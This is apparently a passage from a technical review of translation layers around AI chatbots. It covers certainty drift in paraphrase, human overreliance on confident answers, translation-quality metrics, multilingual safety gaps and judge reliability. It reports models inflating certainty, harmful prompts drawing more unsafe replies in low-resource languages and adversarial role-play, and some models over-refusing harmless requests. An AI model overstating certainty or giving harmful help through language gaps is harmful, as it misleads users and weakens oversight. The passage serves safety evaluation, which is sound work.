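where *c* is how certain a text sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. A positive δ means that the rewriting raised the certainty. They found it hard to score a text's certainty on its own, so another model, GPT-5.4-mini, compared each pair directly without knowing which text was the original. It did this twice, with the order reversed.

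When the models paraphrased, they changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64.0% of the scientific sentences and 24.3% to 38.3% of the medical ones. When they simplified medical sentences, they changed the certainty of 12.5% to 26.8%. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but on the medical sentences Llama 3.3 lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

When 129 people judged which sentence sounded more certain in a sample of the pairs, their agreement was low. GPT-5.4-mini matched the group's average better than a typical member did, so its judgments are reasonable for overall patterns but doubtful for any single sentence.

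Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. On medical paraphrases, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 29.1% of sentences and the much larger Claude Opus 4.7 changed 27.4%. Explicit instructions to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original level of certainty reduced the average share of sentences with changed certainty in scientific paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases then became about equally common, so the instructions corrected the overall bias better than they prevented changes in individual sentences.

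Belem and colleagues tested only English. Their percentages probably overstate the problem for translation, because a model asked to paraphrase must find different words, while a translator can use the nearest equivalent. In complete X-ray reports, the models changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of sentences, although the researchers have not fully validated their method for longer texts.

The results apply more directly to a service that rewrites replies before translating them, for example to shorten them or make them easier to follow over the phone. Each rewrite can remove a hedge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased its own output, the share of medical sentences that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. For scientific sentences, most of the change happened in the first round.

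A model might strengthen a claim because it believes the claim. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites evidence that models convert words such as "unlikely" into numbers much as people do, but that their beliefs about the statement distort the result. If this also happened in translation, a model could change "may" to "does" in claims it agreed with. Belem and colleagues looked for this effect in their scientific sentences and found no meaningful relationship between a model's beliefs and how it changed the certainty of a claim. They suggest other causes, such as habits learned from science journalism, or training that rewards decisive answers, but did not test them.

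### When readers understand the same word differently

Readers may interpret a translation differently from the original even if it preserves the strength of every word. Doupnik and Richter (2003), in *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, separated the effect of translation from differences between readers in a study of international accounting standards, which use words of probability to set out what a company must report. American accountants and one group of German-speaking accountants judged the same English expressions, while another group of German-speaking accountants judged the German translations.

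Doupnik and Richter compared how three groups of accountants interpreted expressions of uncertainty: Americans reading English, German speakers reading the same English, and German speakers reading a German translation. A difference between the two German-speaking groups suggests that the translation had an effect, because the readers are similar but the words differ. A difference between the Americans and the German speakers who read English suggests that the readers themselves interpret the words differently. The study found both effects, but the differences between readers were more widespread. The accountants were professionals applying technical standards, so ordinary chatbot users might differ even more.

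Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) use a fixed scale of phrases, in which "likely" means a probability above 66% and "very likely" one above 90%. Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation? Interpretations of the probability phrases...*, asked 110 British and 84 Chinese students what probability each phrase suggested.

The IPCC's Chinese report translated "unlikely" with a word that literally means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students in one study gave it a probability of zero. A better translator could have avoided that. But Chinese readers also gave "likely" a median of 50% and "very likely" a median of 70%, although the researchers reported no error in those translations. Both medians were the same for Chinese readers in a second study, conducted with people in parks in London and Jinan.

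British readers did not follow the IPCC's scale well either. Only 37% of the British students put the seven phrases in the intended order, compared with 6% of the Chinese students. In the parks, however, Chinese readers came closer than British readers to the IPCC's intended meaning of "very unlikely".

A median of 50% for "likely" could matter a great deal to a chatbot user. If the answering model writes that a wound is "likely" to be infected, an average Chinese reader may think the chances are even. Choosing more common words would not necessarily help. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* lists "likely" and "very likely" among five expressions that people read similarly enough for use in standard scales in medicine and intelligence work.

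In a later study described by Fordham University, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers in all 24 countries they studied systematically misread the IPCC's phrases. Putting numbers beside the words improved understanding and made readers' interpretations more similar across languages, which is partly why Budescu (2016) recommended it to the IPCC.

### How people act on confident answers

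A chatbot's wording matters mainly because it affects whether people check the answer. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured this in two stages. They first had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The prompt included ten examples showing how to add an expression of confidence, because the models rarely do so unprompted. People then sorted GPT-4o's expressions into weak, moderate and strong, and classifiers trained on their judgments sorted the Llama models' expressions.

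The models partly followed each language's conventions for expressing confidence. About 4% of GPT-4o's expressions in English were weak, such as "I think", compared with 59% in Japanese. Strong expressions made up 42% in English and 80% in Mandarin.

In the second stage, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models had produced too few weak expressions in it. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…". The person chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Because the same people took part in both languages, differences in how trusting they were in general could not explain the results.

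Rathi and colleagues combined the two stages in one formula:

overreliance risk = reliance on strengtheners × share of strongly worded answers that are wrong

For GPT-4o in English, people relied on 66.34% of answers with a strengthener, and 11.26% of the model's strongly worded answers were wrong. The risk was therefore 0.6634 × 0.1126, or 7.47%. In Japanese it was 0.7891 × 0.1485, or 11.72%.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
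|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strengtheners | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |

Multiplying the two rates gives only an estimate of the risk from a single strongly worded answer, because the rate for the models came from exam questions and the rate for people came from geography questions. The estimate doesn't account for how often the model gives such answers, or for wrong answers that people trust despite a hedge.

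The Japanese participants were more likely to rely on both confident and hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers often use phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" in ordinary speech, so a reader may take them as politeness rather than doubt. In French and German, reliance on weak and moderate expressions did not differ significantly from English.

Rathi and colleagues used replies that the models had written in each language, not translations of English replies, so their results suggest how a pipeline could fail but don't measure one. An outbound translator might turn "I think this mushroom is edible" into Japanese word for word, and the hedge might still not prompt the reader to check. A test of the translation would miss this problem. Replies translated from English would also contain fewer hedges than replies written in Japanese, since GPT-4o used weak expressions much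 less often in English.

The formula also suggests that translation can reduce risk. When GPT-4o answers in English, 11.26% of its strongly worded answers are wrong, a lower share than when it answers in French, German or Japanese. Multiplying 11.26% by reliance in the user's language gives a rough risk of 6.1% for French, 7.0% for German and 8.9% for Japanese. All three are lower than the risk when GPT-4o answers directly in those languages, although the Japanese figure is still above the English one. These estimates assume that people treat a translated strengthener like one the model wrote, and that the inbound translator conveys the question correctly. For Japanese, the advantage would disappear if translation errors raised the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong to about 15%.

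Dropping a hedge may be worse than changing its strength. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain answers, such as "The answer is…", even more than on answers with a strengthener. A translator that drops "I think" therefore produces the kind of sentence people are most likely to trust. The study covered only languages with a lot of digital text, so its findings may not hold for speakers of Swahili or Hindi.

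### What the hedge meant before translation

Preserving a hedge helps the user most if the model hedges when it is likely to be wrong, and models do this poorly. In the study by Rathi and colleagues, GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it used strong expressions than when it used weaker ones. The Llama models were about equally accurate with either kind, so even a perfect French translation of a Llama model's "I think" would give the reader almost no information about whether the answer was right.

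The order of strength can even be reversed. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists the average probability associated with phrases that GPT-4o used on a set of science questions. "I think" averaged 0.71, slightly higher than "almost certain" at 0.68 and "I'm confident" at 0.65. The differences are small and come from one set of questions, but an English reader would expect "I think" to be clearly weaker than the other two.

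Asking a model to rate its own confidence doesn't necessarily help. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were.

A model might still use hedges consistently, even if people would use them differently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They asked each model the same question repeatedly and measured its confidence in a statement as the share of new answers that did not contradict it. They averaged this confidence over all the sentences where the model used a given phrase, such as "perhaps".

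The averages were fairly stable within one set of questions but varied more between sets. Different phrases also had similar averages, so a model's "perhaps" and "probably" often reflected nearly the same confidence. Most models appeared to rank the phrases consistently, but for several this was largely because the researchers had included sentences with no hedge in the ranking. When they removed those sentences, the average correlation between rankings on different sets of questions fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

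For such models, the presence or absence of a hedge is more informative than its wording. An outbound translator that turns "probably" into "perhaps" may lose little of what the model meant, although the reader could still react differently. Turning "some evidence of effect" into "demonstrates the effect" loses more, because it removes the hedge. Confidence here means only consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will count as confident.

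## Measuring how far meaning and safety behaviour drift

A translation layer can change both what a text means and how safely the service behaves. Researchers measure changes in meaning far more often, because they need only the original text and its translation. But a good score for meaning is a poor predictor of whether a particular refusal or warning will survive translation. Common measurement methods also differ in which errors they miss.

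| Instrument | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap score, such as BLEU | The translation and a human translation | A lost "not", since one word barely changes the score |
| Human error annotation | The translation and its source, error by error | Rare errors, since annotation is slow and samples are small |
| Quality estimation | The translation and its source, using a trained model | Errors in long messages, and whether a score is good enough |
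| Round-trip translation | The original and the text that comes back | Errors that the return translation repairs |
| Safety-label agreement | The labels "safe" and "unsafe" before and after | Any change that leaves the label the same, such as a wrong dose |

### Scores for translation quality

Word-overlap metrics score a machine translation by how many words it shares with a human one, so they can miss a reversed meaning. If the human translation is "Do not give her half a tablet", then "Do give her half a tablet" would score high because only "not" is missing. "She must not have even half a tablet" is a good translation but would score lower. Newer metrics such as COMET use a model trained on people's ratings, which makes them more tolerant of paraphrase. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) points out that both kinds of metric normally need a human translation for comparison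 and match human judgement imperfectly, especially for good translations and low-resource languages.

In the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) system, human annotators mark each error in a translation and give it a type and a severity, and translations lose more points for severe errors. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) cites a convention that a translation scoring above 80 is generally fit for use, while anything lower should go to a human reviewer.

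That threshold suits whole documents better than safety warnings. Suppose a major error takes off five points per hundred words. A 100-word reply whose only error is a missing "not" would score 95 and pass easily. Builders therefore need the number of severe errors as well as the score. The Seattle hospital study of discharge instructions reported that number.

Scores also depend on the instructions annotators receive. Zhang and colleagues told theirs to give a translation that changed "hotwire a car" to "start a car" only 2 or 3 out of 5, however grammatical it was. An annotator rating only fluency might have given it a 5.

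A live service has no human translation to compare with, so it would need *quality estimation*, in which a model uses only the source and the translation to predict how people would rate the translation. COMET-Kiwi is a widely used model for this. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that its scores are useful for comparisons but do not correspond to fixed levels of quality.

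*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, the October 2026 study that translated safety and mathematics tests into 11 languages, used COMET-Kiwi with similar caution. Average scores ranged from 0.81 for Arabic to 0.86 for Bengali, but the researchers did not conclude that the Bengali translations were better, because the scale can differ between languages. They also left out the real chatbot conversations in their collection. Those messages often ran to several paragraphs, as a chatbot's replies can, and contained code, whereas COMET-Kiwi was trained on single sentences.

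Automatic scores are also weak at finding the bad translations within a language. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 315 translated prompts in each of three languages and compared the ratings with four automatic measures. The average correlation was 0.29 for Bengali, 0.24 for Thai and 0.09 for Chinese (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlations may be low partly because the native speakers rated 89% of the translations good or excellent, which left little variation to detect. Even so, a builder who sent the lowest-scoring Chinese translations for review would probably miss many of the worst ones.

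The same kinds of score work much better for comparing models. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) found that translation quality correlates well with performance on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading. A comparison averages over many sentences, so a metric's mistakes on individual ones largely cancel out, but checking whether one warning survived depends on a single sentence's score.

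### Round trips

Round-trip translation requires no human translation and no judge who reads the user's language. For M-GATE, Burkert and colleagues had 53 models translate 100 English texts, most of them single sentences, into 29 languages. In a separate request, each model translated its own output back into English. Three smaller models then compared the result with the original and scored from 1 to 5 how well it preserved the meaning. On a sample of 300 round trips, the judges' average score correlated at 0.78 with the average from three professional linguists.

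Skorobogat and colleagues report an even closer match with users' preferences. They ranked models by round-trip quality and by users' votes on LMArena, a website where people compare models' answers, and found a correlation of 0.94. With only six model versions in the comparison, this means the two rankings differed only in the order of one neighbouring pair. The comparison also covered seven widely used languages, and people vote for answers they like, which need not be faithful translations. The result supports using round trips to choose between models, but it is weak evidence about warnings in Somali.

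The main weakness of a round-trip test is that translating the text back into English can hide an error in what the user reads. In the notation used earlier, let y be the answering model's English reply, T2 the outbound translator and B the translator back into English. The test compares y with B(T2(y)), but the user reads T2(y).

As noted earlier, the French *peut* can come back as "may", so the test finds no change even though the French reader read a stronger word. The more cautious *pourrait réduire* is the better translation, but it could come back as "might reduce" and so look worse. Using a different translator to translate back into English would not solve this, because "may" is a correct translation of *peut*.

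This limits what one of M-GATE's more encouraging results shows. While looking for harder test sentences, Burkert and colleagues tried many kinds of potentially difficult expression in seven languages. Numbers, dates, idioms and the strength of words such as "may" and "must" nearly all came back intact. That is good evidence that a leading model seldom loses them altogether, but much weaker evidence that readers of the intermediate translation saw a word of the same strength. French was not one of the seven languages, but *peut* would have passed the same test.

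The models did lose information about who had done what. In passages about two people of the same gender, "she dismissed his concerns" might become "the concerns were dismissed". In a message about domestic violence, this change could remove any mention of the person responsible.

A round-trip test can also raise a false alarm when the outbound translation is good but the return translation introduces errors. Because the test checks only the final English, it does not show which direction failed, which is what a builder who buys the two directions from different suppliers most needs to know.

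Some of these problems matter less if the test measures how well a later model does its job. In *Downstream Effects of Translation Scale with Language Difficulty*, a short paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Kulkarni, Latheef and colleagues translated English texts into eight languages (German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Chinese, Hindi and Thai) and back. They then gave the resulting texts to models that extracted findings from radiology reports or searched for relevant texts. The source texts and the models stayed the same, so any loss came from translation.

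Performance fell more for languages that the US State Department classes as harder for English speakers to learn, with an absolute correlation of at least 0.83. COMET scores tracked this loss, so they are an easy way to flag it in this kind of work. With only eight languages, though, difficulty is hard to separate from other differences between European and Asian languages. Neither task involved refusals or warnings.

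When the researchers repeated the round trip, performance fell mostly in the early rounds and then levelled off, probably because the first trip removes whatever the translator cannot preserve, leaving text that later trips change little. If so, tests that begin with prompts machine-translated from English may underestimate the errors of inbound translation, because those prompts, unlike a message typed by a Swahili speaker, have already been through a translator once.

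### Comparing safety labels

A more direct test checks whether a text that was unsafe before translation is still unsafe afterwards. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) describe using such a test at NVIDIA while building training data for a multilingual guardrail. They translated labelled English examples into eight languages with Google's service, then back into English. An existing English guardrail labelled the original and the back-translated text, and the researchers kept an example only if the two labels matched.

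They reasoned that a changed label harms a guardrail's training more than a small change in meaning does. A guardrail can still learn to recognise a threat from an example with a slightly wrong word, but a threat that has become harmless trains it incorrectly. A second filter, in which a language model rated each translation, removed the worst of the other errors. Quality filtering slightly raised the guardrail's average score across eight tests, from 83.1 to 84.2 out of 100.

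Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the label filter also discards good translations when translating them back introduces errors. This matters little for training data, since there are plenty of other examples. In a conversation, keeping a bad translation matters more. A guardrail would probably label the paracetamol advice in the earlier example safe both before and after its mistranslation, so the filter would miss the error.

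The October study had a Gemma model label each prompt directly in English and in all 11 other languages, without translating it back into English. The label matched the English one for 92.6% of translations. Of the prompts that the model labelled harmful in English, it labelled 6.7% harmless after translation. Translation cannot explain all of these changes, because the model often mislabelled the English prompts too.

 

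It agreed with the datasets' labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts and on 85.2% to 88.4% of the translations, depending on the language. The researchers treat this drop of at most 3.5 points as a rough sign of how many labels translation changed. The labels matched for 99.2% of blunt requests, and most of the disagreement came from borderline ones.

When the same Gemma model compared each translation with its English source, it judged that 99.6% had kept the intent or, for mathematics, the content. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result, which probably exaggerates drift because it includes the model's own inconsistency. The 99.6% figure probably understates drift, because language models tend to be lenient judges. The researchers planned a check by bilingual people but had no results from it when they published.

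A separate language detector found that 1.2% of the translations were still in English. A check for preserved meaning would pass these, because an untranslated sentence keeps its meaning, but they would be useless to a user who reads no English.

### Translation quality and safety behaviour

If mistranslation were the main reason that models behave less safely in some languages, the worst translations should produce the largest safety gaps. Zhang and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that separates a candidate's ability from a question's difficulty. Here the candidates are AI models and the questions are harmful prompts. The probability of a safe answer is

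P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. On the model's side, θ is its general safety and δ adjusts that for the language. On the prompt's side, β is its difficulty in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is whatever extra difficulty this prompt has in this language. The factor α describes how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. A high τ means that a prompt drew more unsafe answers in, say, Bengali than its English version and the other Bengali prompts would predict.

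Better translations had slightly lower values of τ, but the correlation was only about −0.10, so translation quality accounted for about 1% of the variation in τ. When native speakers' ratings replaced the automatic scores, the correlation was −0.01.

Among the 50 largest gaps, however, the researchers found six severe mistranslations, when chance would predict about two. In Bengali, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", and a question about selling drugs to children had become one about selling medicine. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink had become one about how to drink it secretly. The hot-wiring prompt, in seven languages, produced seven of the 15 largest gaps.

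Both findings can be true because severe errors are rare. If 945 translations each score 0.85 and six of them then drop to zero, the average falls only to 0.845, too little to notice. The weak correlation also comes from a dataset in which most translations were good, so it may not hold for a translator that makes many more mistakes. An answer to a prompt about warming a car may also count as a safety failure even though it doesn't help a thief. A builder would do better to look for the few broken messages, since improving the average may not fix them.

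The October study shows the reverse case, in which meaning survives translation but behaviour still changes. Its judge rated 99.7% of the translated adversarial prompts as keeping their intent. Most of these prompts used elaborate role-play. Yet Qwen2.5-7B refused 18.9% of the harmful ones in English and 60.0% in Bengali, while Llama-3.1-8B refused 28.9% and 56.7%. The researchers attribute this to the models following long role-play less competently in other languages. On direct requests outside English, Llama refused fewer harmful prompts and Qwen refused more harmless ones, changes that a single combined safety score would have hidden.

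These particular shifts would not occur in a pipeline, because the answering model there reads English. But they show that a meaning score cannot replace testing what the model does.

Shukla and colleagues studied in February 2026 which kinds of harm persist after translation. They took 140 prompts that used adversarial wording and 140 that described realistic harmful situations, translated them into five Indian languages, and had students fluent in each language correct the translations. Three open models answered the prompts, and a fourth model classified whether each reply was a refusal and whether it was harmful. The table shows the average percentages. The last column gives the percentage of replies that were neither refusals nor harmful, assuming that no reply was both.

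| Language | Refused | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3 | 4.7 | 56.0 |
| Hindi | 43.8 | 6.1 | 50.1 |
| Marathi | 40.7 | 10.4 | 48.9 |
| Assamese | 29.9 | 10.2 | 59.9 |
| Gujarati | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.0 |
| Kannada | 21.4 | 21.1 | 57.5 |

Harmful answers rose most for adversarially worded prompts and less for prompts about realistic situations. According to the paper, the realistic prompts mainly led to confused or invented replies and added little to the counts of refusals and harmful answers. The smaller rise therefore does not necessarily mean that translation weakened these prompts.

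About half the replies in every language were neither refusals nor harmful. One model, asked in Kannada for a phishing email, replied with facts about the Kannada language. The average share of such replies was 56.0% in both English and Gujarati, which doesn't support Shukla and colleagues' claim that it was much smaller in English than in Indian languages. They regard its size in Indian languages as a sign that safety training has broken down. These replies are still worth counting separately, because a test with only two outcomes cannot distinguish a sensible answer from an irrelevant one.

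### Unreliable judges

Nearly all these results depend on a model that labels replies, and such models can be much less reliable in some languages than in others. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (Shin and Hwang, 2026) compared two of them with human judgements on 50 items per language. Qwen's guardrail agreed with people on 100% of the Korean items, 86% of the Bengali and Telugu ones, and 70% of the Swahili ones. A Gemma model agreed on 88% in Korean and 64% in Swahili.

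The gap between Korean and Swahili is too large to be due to chance, even with samples of only 50. Allowing for sampling error, the Qwen guardrail's true agreement would be at least 93% in Korean and between 56% and 81% in Swahili. The human annotators read Korean translations made by GPT-5, so some of the disagreement in Swahili may come from the translation.

The choice of judge can change a study's conclusion. The Gemma judge labelled 37.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's Korean replies unsafe, and the Qwen guardrail labelled 36.1% of the same replies unsafe. For Swahili replies, the figures were 55.9% and 14.7%. The model therefore looks much less safe in Swahili than in Korean under the Gemma judge, but much safer under the Qwen guardrail.

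Even a judge with no bias towards either answer can create a false difference between languages. Let h be the true share of harmful replies, s the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The share it reports as harmful is then:

s × h + f × (1 − h)

Suppose 10% of replies are harmful in both English and Swahili. If the English judge flags 95% of harmful replies and 5% of harmless ones, the measured rate of harm in English is 14%. If the Swahili judge flags 70% of harmful replies and 30% of harmless ones, the measured rate in Swahili is 34%. The Swahili service then appears more than twice as harmful as the English one, although the two are equally safe. The weaker judge also understates real changes. If harm in Swahili doubled to 20%, the measured rate would rise by only four points, to 38%.

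Stronger judges do better. GPT-5.2, which labelled the replies for Zhang and colleagues, agreed with human annotators on whether a reply was safe for 93% to 97% of a sample in ten languages. But the annotators read most of those languages through Google Translate, so this check has the same weakness as the Korean one. Translating replies into English before judging them has this problem too, because the translation may remove flaws from a reply or add new ones. A builder therefore needs native speakers to grade at least a sample of replies in the users' language.

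### Locating the fault

A fairly simple experiment can separate the harm done by translating the user's message from the harm done by translating the reply, which none of the tests above can do. The builder collects messages that native speakers wrote in their own language and runs each one through the pipeline with either a human or a machine translator at each end, which gives four conditions. Native speakers then read each final reply next to the original message, without knowing which condition produced it, and judge whether it is acceptable. The scores below are invented percentages of acceptable replies.

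| | Human translation out | Machine translation out |
|---|---|---|
| **Human translation in** | 96 | 92 |
| **Machine translation in** | 90 | 85 |

The losses follow by subtraction:

- inbound loss: 96 − 90 = 6 points;
- outbound loss: 96 − 92 = 4 points;
- total loss with machines at both ends: 96 − 85 = 11 points;
- interaction: 11 − 6 − 4 = 1 point.

The interaction is the extra loss that appears only when both translators are machines. It could arise if a garbled question leads the answering model to write a longer, more qualified reply, which is harder to translate. A negative interaction would mean the two machines' errors partly cancel, as they can in round-trip translation. For example, the inbound translator might choose the wrong English name for a crop, and the outbound translator might turn that name back into the farmer's original word.

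The four points between 96 and 100 come from mistakes by the answering model and the human translators, not from machine translation.

A builder deciding which translator to improve should start from the current service's score of 85. Replacing the inbound machine translator with one as good as the human translators would raise the score to 92, a gain of seven points. Doing the same for the outbound translator would raise it to 90, a gain of five. Each gain is one point larger than the corresponding loss in the list because fixing either translator also removes the loss from their interaction.

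The answering model needs to run only on the two English versions of each message, because the human and machine translators can both work from the same English reply. Any difference between their translations must then come from outbound translation. The inbound comparison is noisier because the model may answer differently on each run, so the builder should repeat those runs.

If each condition used a different set of 1,000 messages, the margins of error would be about two points for the inbound and outbound losses and nearly four for the interaction. That would be enough to detect losses of six and four points, but detecting an interaction of one point would take around 13,000 messages per condition. Using the same messages in all four conditions should reduce both the margins of error and the number of messages needed, because easy and difficult messages would then affect every score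 alike.

The builder should also score harmful requests, harmless requests and emergencies separately. A translator that causes more refusals would improve the first score and worsen the second, while a combined score could stay at 85. For a voice service, testing both human and machine transcripts would add a third comparison and double the number of conditions to eight. This would be worthwhile for a service like the Indian farm-advice line, where "mushroom" had become "mosquitoes" before the translator received it.

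## Overseeing a chain of models

A builder who tests the inbound translator, the answering model and the outbound translator separately gets three scores. The builder can combine these with simple arithmetic into a score for the whole service only if each model was tested on the kind of text it receives in the pipeline, which is usually not the case.

### Combining separate test results

Suppose that T1 preserves everything that matters for safety in 97% of conversations, M responds safely in 98%, and T2 preserves the safety of the reply in 96%. If the failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one stage makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely, all three stages succeed in

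0.97 × 0.98 × 0.96 = 0.913

or 91.3% of conversations.

Real failures are probably not independent, since a long, badly spelled message can cause trouble at every stage. The builder can still calculate the minimum share of conversations without a failure. The stages fail in 3%, 2% and 4% of conversations. At worst, no two failures occur in the same conversation, so 9% of conversations contain a failure and 91% contain none. At best, the failures overlap completely and 96% contain none.

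Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, give the general rule. For m stages with success rates p₁ to pₘ:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₘ)

The minimum success rate that can be guaranteed for the whole chain falls quickly as the chain gets longer. A voice service adds speech recognition and speech synthesis, and if each of its five stages succeeds 96% of the time, the guaranteed minimum is only 80%. For four stages that each succeed 75% of the time, it is zero.

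If failures tend to occur in the same conversations, the chain's success rate is higher than 91.3%, so multiplying the rates gives a cautious estimate. The same overlap makes backup checks less effective. Suppose a guardrail misses 10% of harmful requests and the answering model fails to refuse 10%. If the failures are independent, 1% of harmful requests get past both, but this rises to 10% if the guardrail and the model fail on the same requests.

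Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this kind of overlap in 18,000 tasks where one model handed work to another. When both were copies of the same Mistral model, they both failed on 90.0% of the tasks where at least one failed. Each copy succeeded about 61% of the time, so the overlap would have been about 24% if their failures were independent. Pairing two different models reduced the overlap significantly, but choosing them from different companies made no significant further difference. If safety checks behave the same way, builders who use one model as both guardrail and answering model get far less protection than they would expect from the 1% figure.

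The arithmetic also assumes that three successful stages add up to a safe conversation. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no list of approved components can ensure this, because two components can each be safe with some partner but unsafe with each other. For example, a translator that leaves local drug names untranslated may be safe with a model that knows those names, and a model that doesn't know them may be safe with a translator that explains them. If a builder combines the first translator with the second model, a dangerous drug can pass unrecognised. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a related result, that two AI agents can reach a forbidden outcome by combining their abilities even if neither could reach it alone. Both proofs rule out a general guarantee from component tests, but they don't show that any particular pipeline is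 unsafe.

The arithmetic can also be too pessimistic, because a later stage sometimes corrects an earlier mistake. The chatbot for health workers in India did this when it guessed that "mother-in-law" should have been "breath".

### Scores measured on the wrong text

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use an exact formula that needs no assumption about independence. Applied to a translation pipeline, it reads:

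P(all succeed) = P(T1 succeeds) × P(M succeeds | T1 succeeds) × P(T2 succeeds | T1 and M succeed)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the middle factor is M's success rate on requests that T1 has translated correctly. A developer's safety test normally measures M's success rate on English that people wrote.

Suppose M's rate is 98% on natural English but 93% on translated English. Using the lower rate reduces the estimate for independent failures from 91.3% to 86.6%, and the minimum from 91% to 86%. The minimum accounts for any pattern of overlap between failures, but it is still too high if the builder measured M's rate on natural English.

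The real drop may be small for some languages, since the average refusal rate barely changed in Zhou and colleagues' round-trip experiment. T2's score can mislead as M's can, because a translator that scores well on news sentences may have to translate long replies full of doses, conditions and warnings.

Testing the whole pipeline on real messages avoids the problem. If native speakers judge 913 of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations acceptable, the builder can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 89.7%, no matter how the models' failures overlap. Bhardwaj and colleagues stress that such a result holds only for the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of models that the builder tested. The builder has to measure the rates again after a model update, according to Bensalem and colleagues. A service that rents its translator may not control when updates happen.

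*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) goes further, arguing that safety belongs only to a whole system in its setting, including the people and organisations that use it. It calls safety claims about components without a context of use "merely technical artifice". That seems too strong for a translation pipeline. A translator that reverses one warning in ten is a bad choice in almost any setting, and testing the translator on its own is the easiest way to find such errors.

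### A contract for each model

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* lets engineers draw conclusions about a system by checking its parts separately. For each part, they write a contract with an assumption about its input and a guarantee that its output must meet whenever the assumption holds. The parts are compatible if each part's guarantee implies the next part's assumption.

Software engineers have used similar contracts for decades. Bensalem and colleagues adapt them to language models by attaching a probability to each guarantee. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms and bring water if needed. One layer checks the robot's plan against the rules, the next checks that conditions in the building allow it, and the last prevents collisions.

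A contract for a Swahili service might look like this:

| Model | Assumption about the input | Guarantee about the output |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Swahili text within the length limit | English text with the same numbers and the same intent, and no refusal or answer |
| M | English text with the user's intent | No harmful help, and a warning or hedge where the reply needs one |
| T2 | English text within the length limit | Swahili text with the same numbers, in which refusals are still refusals and warnings are as strong |

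An ordinary program can check the length limit, the language and the numbers, but these checks need care. A translation may turn "two tablets" into "2 tablets", and language detectors confuse closely related languages such as Indonesian and Malay. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes machine-checked proofs for the structured steps between a language model's output and the decision that depends on it. Such proofs could cover a dose or a label, but they would be hard to apply to a paragraph of advice.

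Software can check other clauses, such as "no refusal", only with some rate of error. To catch refusals in any language, *HaloGuard 1.0* compared each translation's meaning with 16 standard refusals. Real refusals had similarity scores of 0.85 to 0.95 and genuine translations 0.40 to 0.61, so a threshold of 0.72 separated them well.

"The same intent" is harder because nobody can state exactly how much a message can change before its intent changes. Bensalem and colleagues want contracts that tolerate small violations, which would require measuring the distance between two behaviours. They write that no adequate measure yet exists for the rich meanings that language models handle.

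Similarity and quality scores are not enough to oversee a chain of models. *Proof-Carrying Certificates* points out that a score of 0.84 means little if a paraphrase of the same question scores 0.71. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, Haznitrama and Oh (2026) compared standard quality scores with checklists covering meaning, tone and politeness. For each quality score, 10% to 12% of the Gemini translations in the top quarter met no more than 60% of the checklist. One Korean translation scored 0.895 on CometKiwi but met only 2 of 23 criteria, mainly because its tone was too cold for the situation.

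A language model can check directly whether a translation kept the original's intent, but this check may be useless in the languages where the builder most needs it. When the HaloGuard developers used one to check whether 30 Amharic translations had kept their harmful intent, it rejected 29. Manual review and the refusal check found those translations accurate. The developers switched off the intent check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

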